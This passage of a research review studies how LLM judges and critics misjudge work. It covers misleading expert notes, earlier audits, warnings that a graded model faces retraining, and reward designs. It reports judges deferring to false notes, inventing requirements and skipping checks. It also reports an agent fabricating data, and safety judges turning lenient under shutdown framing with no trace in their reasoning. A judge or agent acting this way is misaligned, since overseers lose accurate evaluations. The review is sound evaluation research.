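The repair prompt raised false alarms less for stronger models. The increase was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, and 2.1 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, compared with 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash. These results suggest that the effect may be small for the best current judges, but two pairs of models are not enough to establish a trend.

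With the corrected labels and 10 buggy programs in every 100, Farrag estimates that the verdict-only prompt and the longer repair prompt would each catch 9.9 of the bugs. The verdict-only prompt would raise 3.3 false alarms and the repair prompt 5.3, which lowers precision from 75% to about 65%. But the repair prompt would also supply 9.2 fixes that pass the task's tests. A developer who reads the reviews may accept two extra false alarms in exchange for the fixes, but an automated system that uses only the verdict would gain almost nothing from the longer prompt.

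The explanations of real bugs were also useful. Jin and Chen had found that such explanations described the symptoms in at least 91% of cases but named the right category of bug in only 38% to 75%. Farrag instead had other models check whether each explanation pointed to the defect itself, and 99.5% did.

Fixes for correct code were riskier. Of the 121 fixes proposed for programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, 35 failed the tests or did not run.

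### Why the request changes the verdict

Jin and Chen attribute the extra rejections to the request itself, because asking for a repair implies that something needs repairing. The repair prompt fits this account because it asks for further work only if the judge answers "no". It also produced more false alarms than the explanation prompt for every model except Llama. In a related study, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that agents damaged their own correct work in up to 60% of runs when falsely told it was at fault. However, an explicit accusation suggests a fault much more strongly than a request for a fix does, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that judges became more lenient when a repair had already taken place.

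Farrag's test of a coding agent shows that the assumption can persist even when a judge can run the code. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed 300 HumanEval programs with the repair prompt. It caught every bug but rejected 18.2% of the programs labelled correct. In 168 of the 171 reviews where the agent ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Those runs could show that the fix worked but not that the original program had failed.

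Another possible explanation is that a judge asked to explain its verdict searches for longer and finds more apparent faults. Katzy and colleagues' judges did report more errors when asked about each group of errors separately. But Jin and Chen's repair prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so if a model does not reason before answering, a search during the explanation cannot have caused its verdict.

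Models that reason before they answer could be affected in this way, but the available tests do not show that more reasoning generally makes judges harsher. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84% when it was given about four times as much reasoning. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement from 72% to 84%. Agreement can stay the same when false alarms rise if misses fall equally, but Mahmud reports false alarms separately and found that Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of correct hardware modules both with and without extended thinking.

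False-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8% across the twelve models Mahmud tested. The five that reasoned before answering all stayed below 16%. Reasoning models can therefore still raise many false alarms, but none of the five had one of the highest rates.

The order of the output has a clearer effect, at least for models that answer briefly. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first, then a short reason. To find out what reduced false alarms, Mahmud tested three models, separately varying whether the reason came before the verdict and whether the prompt told the judge to trace the circuit step by step. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate, then the miss rate.

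| Model | Verdict first | Verdict first, with tracing | Reason first | Reason first, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% / 1.8% | 61.4% / 3.5% | 33.3% / 10.5% | 19.3% / 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% / 2.6% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 18.4% / 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% | 27.2% / 2.6% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

Tracing did little when the verdict came first. Putting the reason first reduced false alarms for all three models, and adding tracing reduced them further. Gemma became better at discriminating, with d′ rising from 2.10 to 2.81 between the first and last columns. For GPT-4.1 mini, d′ rose only from 1.85 to 1.98 while misses increased fivefold, so most of the drop in false alarms came from a higher threshold for reporting a fault.

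Some judges contradicted their own earlier verdicts. GPT-4.1 mini called a correct module buggy and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect." Mahmud found 15 such reversals when judges gave the verdict before the reason, and none when they gave the reason first. Jin and Chen saw similar contradictions in code review. In 93% of the cases where GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, it had rejected the program while arguing that the code was correct. Gemini mostly did the reverse, accepting programs while describing faults in them.

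A forced early answer can also distort a choice between two responses. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that did not always begin their output with a verdict. When they did not, swapping the order of the responses changed the choice read from the first word or word fragment in 89.7% of cases, and the choice read after the judge had finished writing in 47.5%. Even so, overall accuracy differed between the two methods by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

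Putting the reason first does not always help. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested judges on open-ended tasks and found that, in five of eight settings, they were most accurate when they gave the verdict before the critique. In Mahmud's study, the reason-first prompt with tracing slightly raised false alarms for gpt-oss-120b and Claude Haiku 5.5. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to answer without first explaining.

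The two alternative prompts in Jin and Chen's 2025 study removed the repair step, but they also moved the verdict to the end of the output. The new order could account for part of the drop in false alarms.

Jin and Chen's main experiment cannot separate the causes either. Compared with the explanation prompt, the repair prompt adds a request for a fix and also stops asking for a reason when the code is correct. Jin and Chen tested only one wording of each type of request, and they acknowledge that a longer prompt may suggest a stricter standard, such as good programming practice. Farrag reused the prompts and so could not resolve these questions. Jin and Chen's filter, which tests proposed fixes, corrects verdicts but does not show why the judge got them wrong. A more direct test would reverse the request and ask for a detailed justification only when the judge accepts the code. If false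 alarms then fell, the cause would be which verdict requires the extra work. If they still rose, the length of the request would be a more likely cause.

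## How hints, stakes and earlier checks change a verdict

Text that accompanies a piece of work can change a judge's verdict even when it contains no evidence about the work. Falsely telling a judge that someone has already found the work good or bad makes it more likely to agree. Sentences about the consequences of a verdict, and earlier checks in the same conversation, have mostly made judges more lenient. In studies that recorded both false alarms and missed faults, the added text mainly changed how much evidence the judge needed before reporting a fault.

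### A false note from an expert

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges of AI agents. Each judge read the full record of an agent's attempt at a task and, depending on the task, could also run code, query a database, inspect files or search the web. It then decided whether the agent had succeeded. Automatic checks determined the correct verdict.

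Brown and colleagues had every judge assess each item three times and took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, and repeated the process. The sentence always contradicted the judge's original verdict. It claimed that a domain expert had reviewed the agent's work and was confident either that it met all the requirements or that it left some unmet.

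The note overturned 38% of Opus's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS's, 24% of Qwen's and 11% of Sonnet's. Rates on single datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts, 36 of which were overturned. Sonnet's low rate on software repairs may partly reflect a preference for its own work, because it had also produced the attempts it was judging.

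A judge's accuracy without the note did not predict how well it resisted the note. Opus was the most accurate without it, with 76.3% of its verdicts right, but its accuracy would have fallen to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges, if every note had pointed away from the correct verdict. Sonnet's would have fallen from 74.7% to 66.8%.

A judge that would otherwise be right can raise a false alarm when given a note that the work failed, or miss a fault when given a note that the work succeeded. The failure notes did more damage on four of the five datasets.

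| Task | Good work condemned after a failure note | Faulty work passed after a success note |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 61% | 34% |
| File organisation | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

Each figure is a share of the verdicts that were correct without the note. Brown and colleagues suggest that software repairs differ because the record often shows the agent's code passing tests, which makes good work harder to fault. The judges may also have seen this widely used benchmark in training.

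The wording of the note had a large effect. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which of seven or nine types of error each failed attempt showed. When a note asserted that the errors were present, Sonnet marked 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22% when the note asked it to verify the same errors. With another wording, an assertion attributed to a domain expert had about twice the effect of one attributed to another model judge (80% compared with 38%).

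Even a weak hint changed some pass-or-fail verdicts. Brown and colleagues showed judges a remark from someone who had only skimmed the record and thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the confident expert. So a colleague's offhand comment, passed along with the work, could affect an automated review.

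### Deferring, inventing evidence and stopping early

To find out how the note changed verdicts, Brown and colleagues had three other model runs compare each judge's investigation with and without it. They sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds.

A judge can check the work correctly and still defer to an expert's note that contradicts its findings. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. When given an expert's note that the work had failed, it ran much the same checks and acknowledged strong evidence of success, but failed the work in deference to the expert. Deferring after a correct check accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's.

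A note saying that the work failed can lead a judge to invent evidence or requirements. One task called for three different, non-empty macros for a text editor. The judge confirmed that the agent had written them and that the output was correct. After a note saying the work had failed, it marked the work down because two of the macros were not "meaningful", which the task had never required. Judges of code invent requirements in the same way.

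In one case, a judge stopped checking early when a note said the work had succeeded. An agent had to analyse a company's employee database but invented a table of 12 employees and analysed that instead. Without the note, the judge used its tools 30 times, found about 300,000 real employees and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the note, it used its tools 11 times, never counted the real employees and gave a score of 95.

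The two open models' errors are more evenly spread over the three kinds. The labels are not fully independent of the judges, because Opus 4.7 was one of the three models that assigned them and had the deciding vote when all three disagreed.

More investigation did not reliably protect a judge's verdict from the note. In runs with more steps, the note overturned more verdicts for both Claude models but fewer for the open models. The judges chose how long to investigate, and difficult items could have taken longer and also led to verdicts that were easier to overturn, so the pattern does not show that the extra steps caused the reversals.

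### What a warning costs

The note sometimes improved a verdict, because when a judge was wrong at first, a note contradicting it pointed towards the right answer. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from seeing the list. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but when given a note that the agent had failed, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't listed.

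About a third of such corrections came from a new, decisive check. In 29%, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right, and in the other 38% it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet:

- A one-line warning told the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion.
- An evidence checklist made it work out the requirements and cite something it had observed for each one.
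- A longer set of instructions, drawn from the judge's past runs, told it to verify claims and follow the literal requirements.
- A second pass without tools overturned any "fail" verdict that did not cite a specific observed failure.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
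| Instructions from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass on failures | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best, but it also prevented more than half of the corrections. Suppose a judge gets 750 of 1,000 items right at first and a note contradicts every verdict. At these rates, the note would make 135 correct verdicts wrong and correct 75 wrong ones, for a net loss of 60 correct verdicts. With the warning, it would make about 38 wrong and correct 30, for a net loss of about 8.

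The warning is therefore worth adding when the notes in a pipeline are often wrong. If the notes come from careful reviewers and are usually right, the warning could do more harm than good by making the judge ignore them. The test probably also overstates the warning's benefit, since Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

### A completed check and repair

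A note about the work can mislead a judge, and an earlier check of different work can also affect its verdict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this with step-by-step solutions to math problems. They used 929 solutions that human annotators had marked correct in every step and 929 that contained an error. The runs with earlier context used 465 of the correct solutions.

Before judging a solution, the model saw a finished exchange in which it had audited a solution to another problem and then written a corrected version. The request to judge the new solution was identical in every condition. In a control condition, the earlier exchange was the same length, but the model had only restated a problem in its own words.

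Compared with this control, the audit and repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. False alarms fell in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the request. The control exchange had little effect, so the drop came from the earlier audit rather than from the longer conversation.

The table compares judging with no earlier exchange to judging after an audit and repair, for one of the wordings.

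| Model | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

All three models became more lenient. The threshold, c, moved in the same direction in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these changes remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. No change in discrimination, d′, remained significant. A small gain in discrimination is still possible, because d′ rose slightly in 13 combinations and the smallest change the study could detect was twice as large for d′ as for c.

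The added leniency probably helped these judges. False alarms fell by more than detections did, and most of Ministral's false alarms, when checked by hand, were plain mistakes. But the same shift would make a judge worse if it already missed too many errors.

No single part of the exchange explains the effect on all three models. The content of the repair mattered most consistently for the Qwen models. For Ministral, the important part was an audit that reported an error. Ministral's false alarms fell by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points when the earlier audit had found a real error.

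Letting the Qwen models reason before answering had a much larger effect than the earlier audit. Without an earlier exchange, reasoning cut the false-alarm rate from 18.5% to 6.3% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 23.2% to 5.9% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The reasoning runs also had a higher limit on output length and produced about 18 times as much output. The audit and repair still lowered the false-alarm rates by 1.3 and 1.1 points, a similar proportion of the new, lower rates. The threshold moved again, but this time balanced accuracy did not clearly improve.

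### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Developers sometimes send many items to a judge in one conversation because it costs less than starting a new conversation for each item. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

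The model's usual answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The effect was roughly twice as strong on items where the model's answers had varied when the item was shown alone. On average, 50 earlier answers had no more effect than 5.

The direction of the change is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Temkit describes a drift towards the tone of the earlier answers, with a general lean towards "no", but by the paper's own definition of bias, all three kinds of history made approval more common. For mostly negative or balanced histories, the paper defines its bias score as the probability of "no" with the history minus the probability without it. The average scores were −0.113 and −0.101, so "no" became about 11 and 10 percentage points less likely. After mostly positive histories, "yes" became about 5 points more likely.

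Other results in the paper support this reading. On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" an average probability of 13% and 14% without a history, and a higher probability after either a mostly positive or a mostly negative one. GPT-4.1 Nano also rejected each of five borderline forum comments listed in the paper ten times out of ten without a history, but approved all five every time after ten mostly negative answers.

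If Temkit's formula is right, both studies found that earlier checks, including those that found fault, made judges more lenient. The studies appear to conflict because Mazaheri and Mazaheri took the described drift to predict that a judge would flag more after an audit reported an error, and presented Ministral's greater leniency as evidence against that prediction.

They also agree that the content of the earlier exchange matters. In a test of two models reviewing code, Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. After these questions, the probability of "no" fell by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, and by 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B. After a balanced history of judgments, it fell by 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

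One model, Qwen3 4B, shifted the other way, and the study had only 21 test items for each question. Still, starting a new conversation for each item is a simple way to remove this influence in either direction.

### Consequences for the system being judged

A judge can also become more lenient when its prompt mentions what will happen to the model it is evaluating. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three judges label 1,520 chatbot responses safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from harmless answers to openly dangerous ones. The judges saw the same responses with a neutral system prompt and with each of three added warnings about consequences:

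- Models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining.
- Models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently withdrawn.
- Models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

The largest change on the two safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With the neutral prompt, it labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, as unsafe. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected mentioning deployment to make judges stricter, because an unsafe model could then reach many people.

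The shift looks like a change of threshold. With the retraining sentence, the share of responses that Qwen2.5-72B labelled unsafe fell from 38.7% to 32.7% for the subtly harmful HarmBench responses and from 10.0% to 7.3% for the harmless ones. If the subtly harmful responses count as faulty and the harmless ones as sound, d′ stays at about 1.0 while c rises from 0.78 to 0.95.

The overall effect is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the HarmBench and WildGuard benchmarks showed leniency, but they count unchanged results as lenient. In their detailed tables, verdicts became more lenient in 46 comparisons and stricter in 16, and did not change in 10. When averaged over the four types of response, verdicts on HarmBench became more lenient for all nine combinations of judge and consequence, while verdicts on WildGuard became stricter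 for three of the nine.

The experiment also lacked a neutral sentence of similar length for comparison. The three consequences are very different but often had the same effect, so the cause could be any statement that the evaluation is important.

Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for references to the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the influence. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "permanently" and "production", which would normally appear in at least some discussions of dangerous requests. Finding no matches may mean the search did not work properly.

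### Why some context makes judges harsher

The false notes pushed verdicts in whichever direction they claimed, while earlier audits mostly made judges lenient, even when those audits had found an error. The most obvious difference is that Brown and colleagues' notes made a claim about the item under review, while Mazaheri and Mazaheri's audits concerned a different problem. An error there gave the judge no reason to expect one in the new solution. None of these studies gave the same judges both kinds of text, so they don't test whether this difference explains the results.

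Timing may explain why a completed repair lowers false alarms while asking for a repair in the same response raises them. Jin and Chen's judges had to write a fix only if they rejected the program. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested a similar condition by telling judges that they would have to repair the solution immediately afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B, false alarms were 2.8 to 3.2 points higher when the repair depended on reporting an error than when it was required regardless of the verdict. This suggests that tying the repair to a reported error can itself make a judge more likely to report one. However, being told about a later repair affected other models differently.

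A judge's initial threshold for flagging faults could also matter. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's judges already flagged too readily, and GPT-4.1 Nano rarely approved code in Temkit's study, although a third of the test items were meant to be clearly good. Such judges have more room to become lenient than harsher. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues' judges already passed most subtly harmful responses and still became more lenient on HarmBench.

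The choice of models also affects the results. Mazaheri and Mazaheri selected judges whose verdicts responded to explicit changes in framing, and excluded two Gemma models whose verdicts did not. On one of the excluded models, Gemma-4-31B, the audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. Their main finding therefore applies only to judges sensitive to framing.

### Setting strictness on purpose

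Developers can try to move a judge's threshold by telling it to be strict or lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri told judges that subtle errors were very rare and that reviewers faced more criticism for false alarms than for misses. This leniency instruction lowered false alarms by 13.9 points for Ministral and 4.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B. The 1.8-point fall for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was too small to distinguish from no effect, but a strictness instruction raised that model's false alarms by 12.3 points.

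Strictness instructions can also affect models of different sizes very differently. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a basic prompt for checking mathematical solutions with one that told the judge to be more critical. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of problems. A detection counted only if the judge found the first wrong step.

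| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.0% → 16.0% | 14.5% → 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% → 60.6% | 17.8% → 16.8% |

When asked to be critical, the smaller model caught a few more errors but rejected many more correct solutions. The larger one improved slightly on both measures. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the improvement may not have come from strictness.

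Zhou and colleagues also changed a model's strictness without changing the prompt. They had Qwen3-8B check the same faulty solutions many times and kept those that it sometimes accepted and sometimes correctly rejected. They then compared its hidden states at the paragraph break just before it assessed the faulty step. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text as it processes it.

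Zhou and colleagues found a direction for "stricter" by averaging the difference between the judge's hidden states before correct rejections and those before mistaken acceptances. Adding this average difference to the hidden states during new checks made the judge reject more. They found a direction for "more lenient" in the same way, using correct solutions that the judge sometimes rejected.

At the most effective settings, the judge accepted 33.3% fewer faulty solutions with the strict direction and rejected 56.5% fewer correct solutions with the lenient direction. But applying either direction to every solution reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as moving a threshold normally does.

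To reduce both, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate from the hidden states whether a solution was correct. Their system made the judge stricter when the solution was probably wrong and more lenient when it was probably right. They applied the change only at paragraph breaks where the hidden state did not already point far enough in the chosen direction.

On difficult competition problems, this method raised the detection rate of FARE-20B, a model trained for judging, from 28.5% to 37.3% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 23.8% to 19.0%. Changing the threshold alone could not have improved both rates. The classifier had learned from solutions with known errors, so it added a second assessment of each solution as well as a way to adjust the system's strictness. The method requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell models online generally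 do not provide.

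## What happens when finding a fault is rewarded

Training can have a more lasting effect on a judge's threshold than a prompt can. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score rewards real findings but doesn't penalize false alarms, a judge can raise its score by flagging faults more often, without getting better at telling faulty work from sound work.

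### When a flag pays

Suppose a real finding earns b, a false alarm costs k and passing an item earns nothing. If an item has a probability p of being faulty, flagging it earns p·b − (1 − p)·k on average. That is more than zero when

p > k / (b + k)

Suppose a judge gains b points for flagging a real fault, loses k points for a false alarm, and scores zero if it doesn't flag. With k = 0, flagging raises its expected score whenever there is any chance of a fault, so it should always flag. With b = 1, it should flag when the probability of a fault exceeds 20% if k = 0.25, or 80% if k = 4.

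If passing a faulty item also carries a penalty, m, the threshold for flagging falls to k / (b + m + k). This penalty is the strongest argument for a judge that flags readily, because a missed fault may expose customers' data, while a false alarm may waste a few minutes of an engineer's time. With b = 1, k = 4 and m = 95, the judge should flag anything with more than a 4% chance of being faulty, even if most of its flags turn out to be wrong.

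The table applies these payoffs to the judge from the earlier invented example, which has a d′ of 2.93 and checks 10,000 items, 200 of them faulty. Each row uses the threshold that gives the judge the highest payoff.

| Payoffs | Flag above | Real flags | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, k = 0 | 0% | 200 | 9,800 | 0 |
| b = 1, k = 0.25 | 20% | 146 | 100 | 54 |
| b = 1, k = 4 | 80% | 73 | 5 | 127 |
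| b = 1, k = 4, m = 95 | 4% | 178 | 430 | 22 |

OpenAI uses a similar rule for its automated code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) also subtract V, the developer's effort to check a finding, whether the finding is right or wrong. The threshold then becomes (k + V) / (b + k). A V of 0.1 raises the 20% threshold to 28% but the 80% threshold only to 82%.

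They set a high threshold for the reviewer to report a fault, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automated checks that train code-writing models, they consider over-sensitivity acceptable and prioritize catching mistakes. False alarms are still a problem there, because a model that learns to satisfy such a check may start writing overly cautious code.

### OpenAI's 2024 critics

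An earlier OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), shows the trade-off in practice, though its models are now mainly of historical interest. It describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on problems in code.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review, which gave the raters a known bug to look for. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

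The contractors compared four critiques of the same program and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. A second model learned to predict the overall rankings, and its predictions became the critic's reward. The penalty for a false alarm therefore depended on how heavily the contractors marked down a critique for inventing a problem.

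Most of the programs used to train the critic contained an inserted bug, so it had little training on correct code. The two main test sets also consisted of programs with known bugs, so they could not be used to measure how often the critic would report bugs in correct programs.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT did, but still far more than human reviewers. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than those written by humans alone.

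McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to control this trade-off without retraining the critic. The program forced the critic to quote part of the code and comment on it, sampled four continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest and then forced another comment. After four rounds it had 28 critiques, and it chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

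For example, suppose one critique has a score of 1.0 and two quoted passages, and another has a score of 0.4 and five passages. A length modifier that adds 0.1 for each passage gives them totals of 1.2 and 0.9, so the first is selected. A modifier of 0.3 gives totals of 1.6 and 1.9, so the second is selected. Users could choose how many false findings to accept for a more complete review, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

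The critic also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that much. The critic apparently found real problems that people had overlooked, though some raters may simply have found its argument persuasive.

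Checklist-based rewards can also favour length. *Sphinx* (2026) scores code reviews by how many checklist points they cover, and adds a length penalty because a longer review is likely to cover more points.

The same choice arises with newer code reviewers. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), two versions of Claude Code found 23–29% of the known problems, but only 7–8% of their comments were correct. The paper's own system found 12–20% of the problems, and 25–38% of its comments were correct. Under the flagging rule, if 7.5% of comments are correct, they are worth having only if the penalty for a false comment is less than about a twelfth of the reward for a real finding. If 25% are correct, the penalty must be less than a third of the reward.

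### How rewards move a critic's threshold

Some reward for finding faults is useful, because models can start out very lenient. Before reinforcement learning, the model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) accepted 98.8% of correct answers but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong reasoning steps it caught from 31.6% to 57.3%.

The simplest reward is one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. If the probability of a fault is p, flagging the work earns p on average and passing it earns 1 − p, so the judge should flag when p is above 50%. A judge that cannot tell good work from bad does best by always giving the more common verdict. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a code judge this way on programs of which 85% were unacceptable, so rejecting every program would have earned 85% of the available reward. The judge's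 reward rose during training, but its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it used its tools less.

The paper's full reward gives most of the credit for a rejection only if the judge supplies a valid input that breaks the program, so an invented fault earns much less. In two training runs that tested a penalty for accepting bad programs, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 increased false alarms on hard problems from 23.3% to 37.1% of acceptable programs. For every 100 acceptable programs, the judge wrongly rejected about 14 more, while the number of bad programs it accepted fell from about 22 to 15.

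Other critics are rewarded indirectly, based on what happens to the work after they criticise it. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model answer maths questions, a critic comment on each answer, and the first model revise it. They tried three rewards: one for a correct revised answer, one for the change in correctness, and one that mainly rewarded turning wrong answers into right ones. *ReCrit* (2026) uses a fourth, with an explicit penalty for making a correct answer wrong.

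The table shows the value each reward assigns. The last column applies the flagging rule, assuming that every flag either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong.

| Reward | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer spoiled | Right answer kept | Wrong answer kept | Flag above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct revision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Change in correctness | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
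| Mainly corrections | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 17% |
| *ReCrit* | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 59% |

A real critic's flag does not always change the answer, and this shifts the thresholds. If flagging corrects only a quarter of the wrong answers but makes half of the right ones wrong, the first two thresholds rise from 50% to 67%.

Xi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The reward given mainly for corrections produced an aggressive critic, which helped to correct more wrong answers but did not effectively reduce the number of right answers changed to wrong ones. The other two rewards produced critics that were too cautious and left many wrong answers uncorrected. With all three, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind, as one would expect if training mostly moved its threshold for finding fault.

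Xi and colleagues first rewarded the critic directly for correct verdicts. In a second stage, they added the reward for correct revisions, kept the verdict reward at a weight of 0.2 and penalised the critic for drifting too far from its first-stage behaviour. On the MATH benchmark, this two-stage training raised the verdict accuracy of a critic based on Qwen2.5-3B from 66.5% to 82.8%, while the better of two methods with only indirect rewards reached 69.3%. Without the verdict reward and the drift penalty in the second stage, accuracy was 77.7%.

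Training a model to repair code can create the same problem. According to *PreciseCoder* (2026), reinforcement learning from unit tests teaches a model to invent bugs in correct code, because the tests score only the finished program, not how much the model changed. An unnecessary edit carries no penalty if the program still passes, so k is zero. *PreciseCoder* instead rewards the precision and recall of the edits, and reports more faithful repairs with about the same pass rate.

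### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A judge can also give the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this weakness in their own reward for a model that checks mathematical proofs. The verifier lists a proof's problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The first version of the reward was

R = R_format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

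where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. If an expert gives a proof 0.5 for a missing step, the verifier can invent a different problem, also give 0.5 and earn the full reward. On a sound proof, an invented problem that lowers the score does reduce the reward, so the gap affects only flawed proofs.

Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. The new reward multiplies the old one by the second model's rating, so a correct score gets no reward if the reasons for it are rated zero. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the ratings came from the same kind of checker that supplied the reward, so part of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to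 write analyses that such a checker rates highly.

Models often reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models judge proofs that experts had marked in detail. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave an explanation that sufficiently matched the experts' for only 55.1% of all invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

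Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and measured both error rates as they added each part of the training. For the last row, they changed only how they used the verifier. It checked each proof eight times, and one rejection was enough to reject the proof.

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
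| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for the reasons too | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| More proofs, mostly faulty | 79.8% | 43.2% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| Added correct proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| Eight checks per proof | 85.0% | 20.6% | 1.86 | −0.11 |

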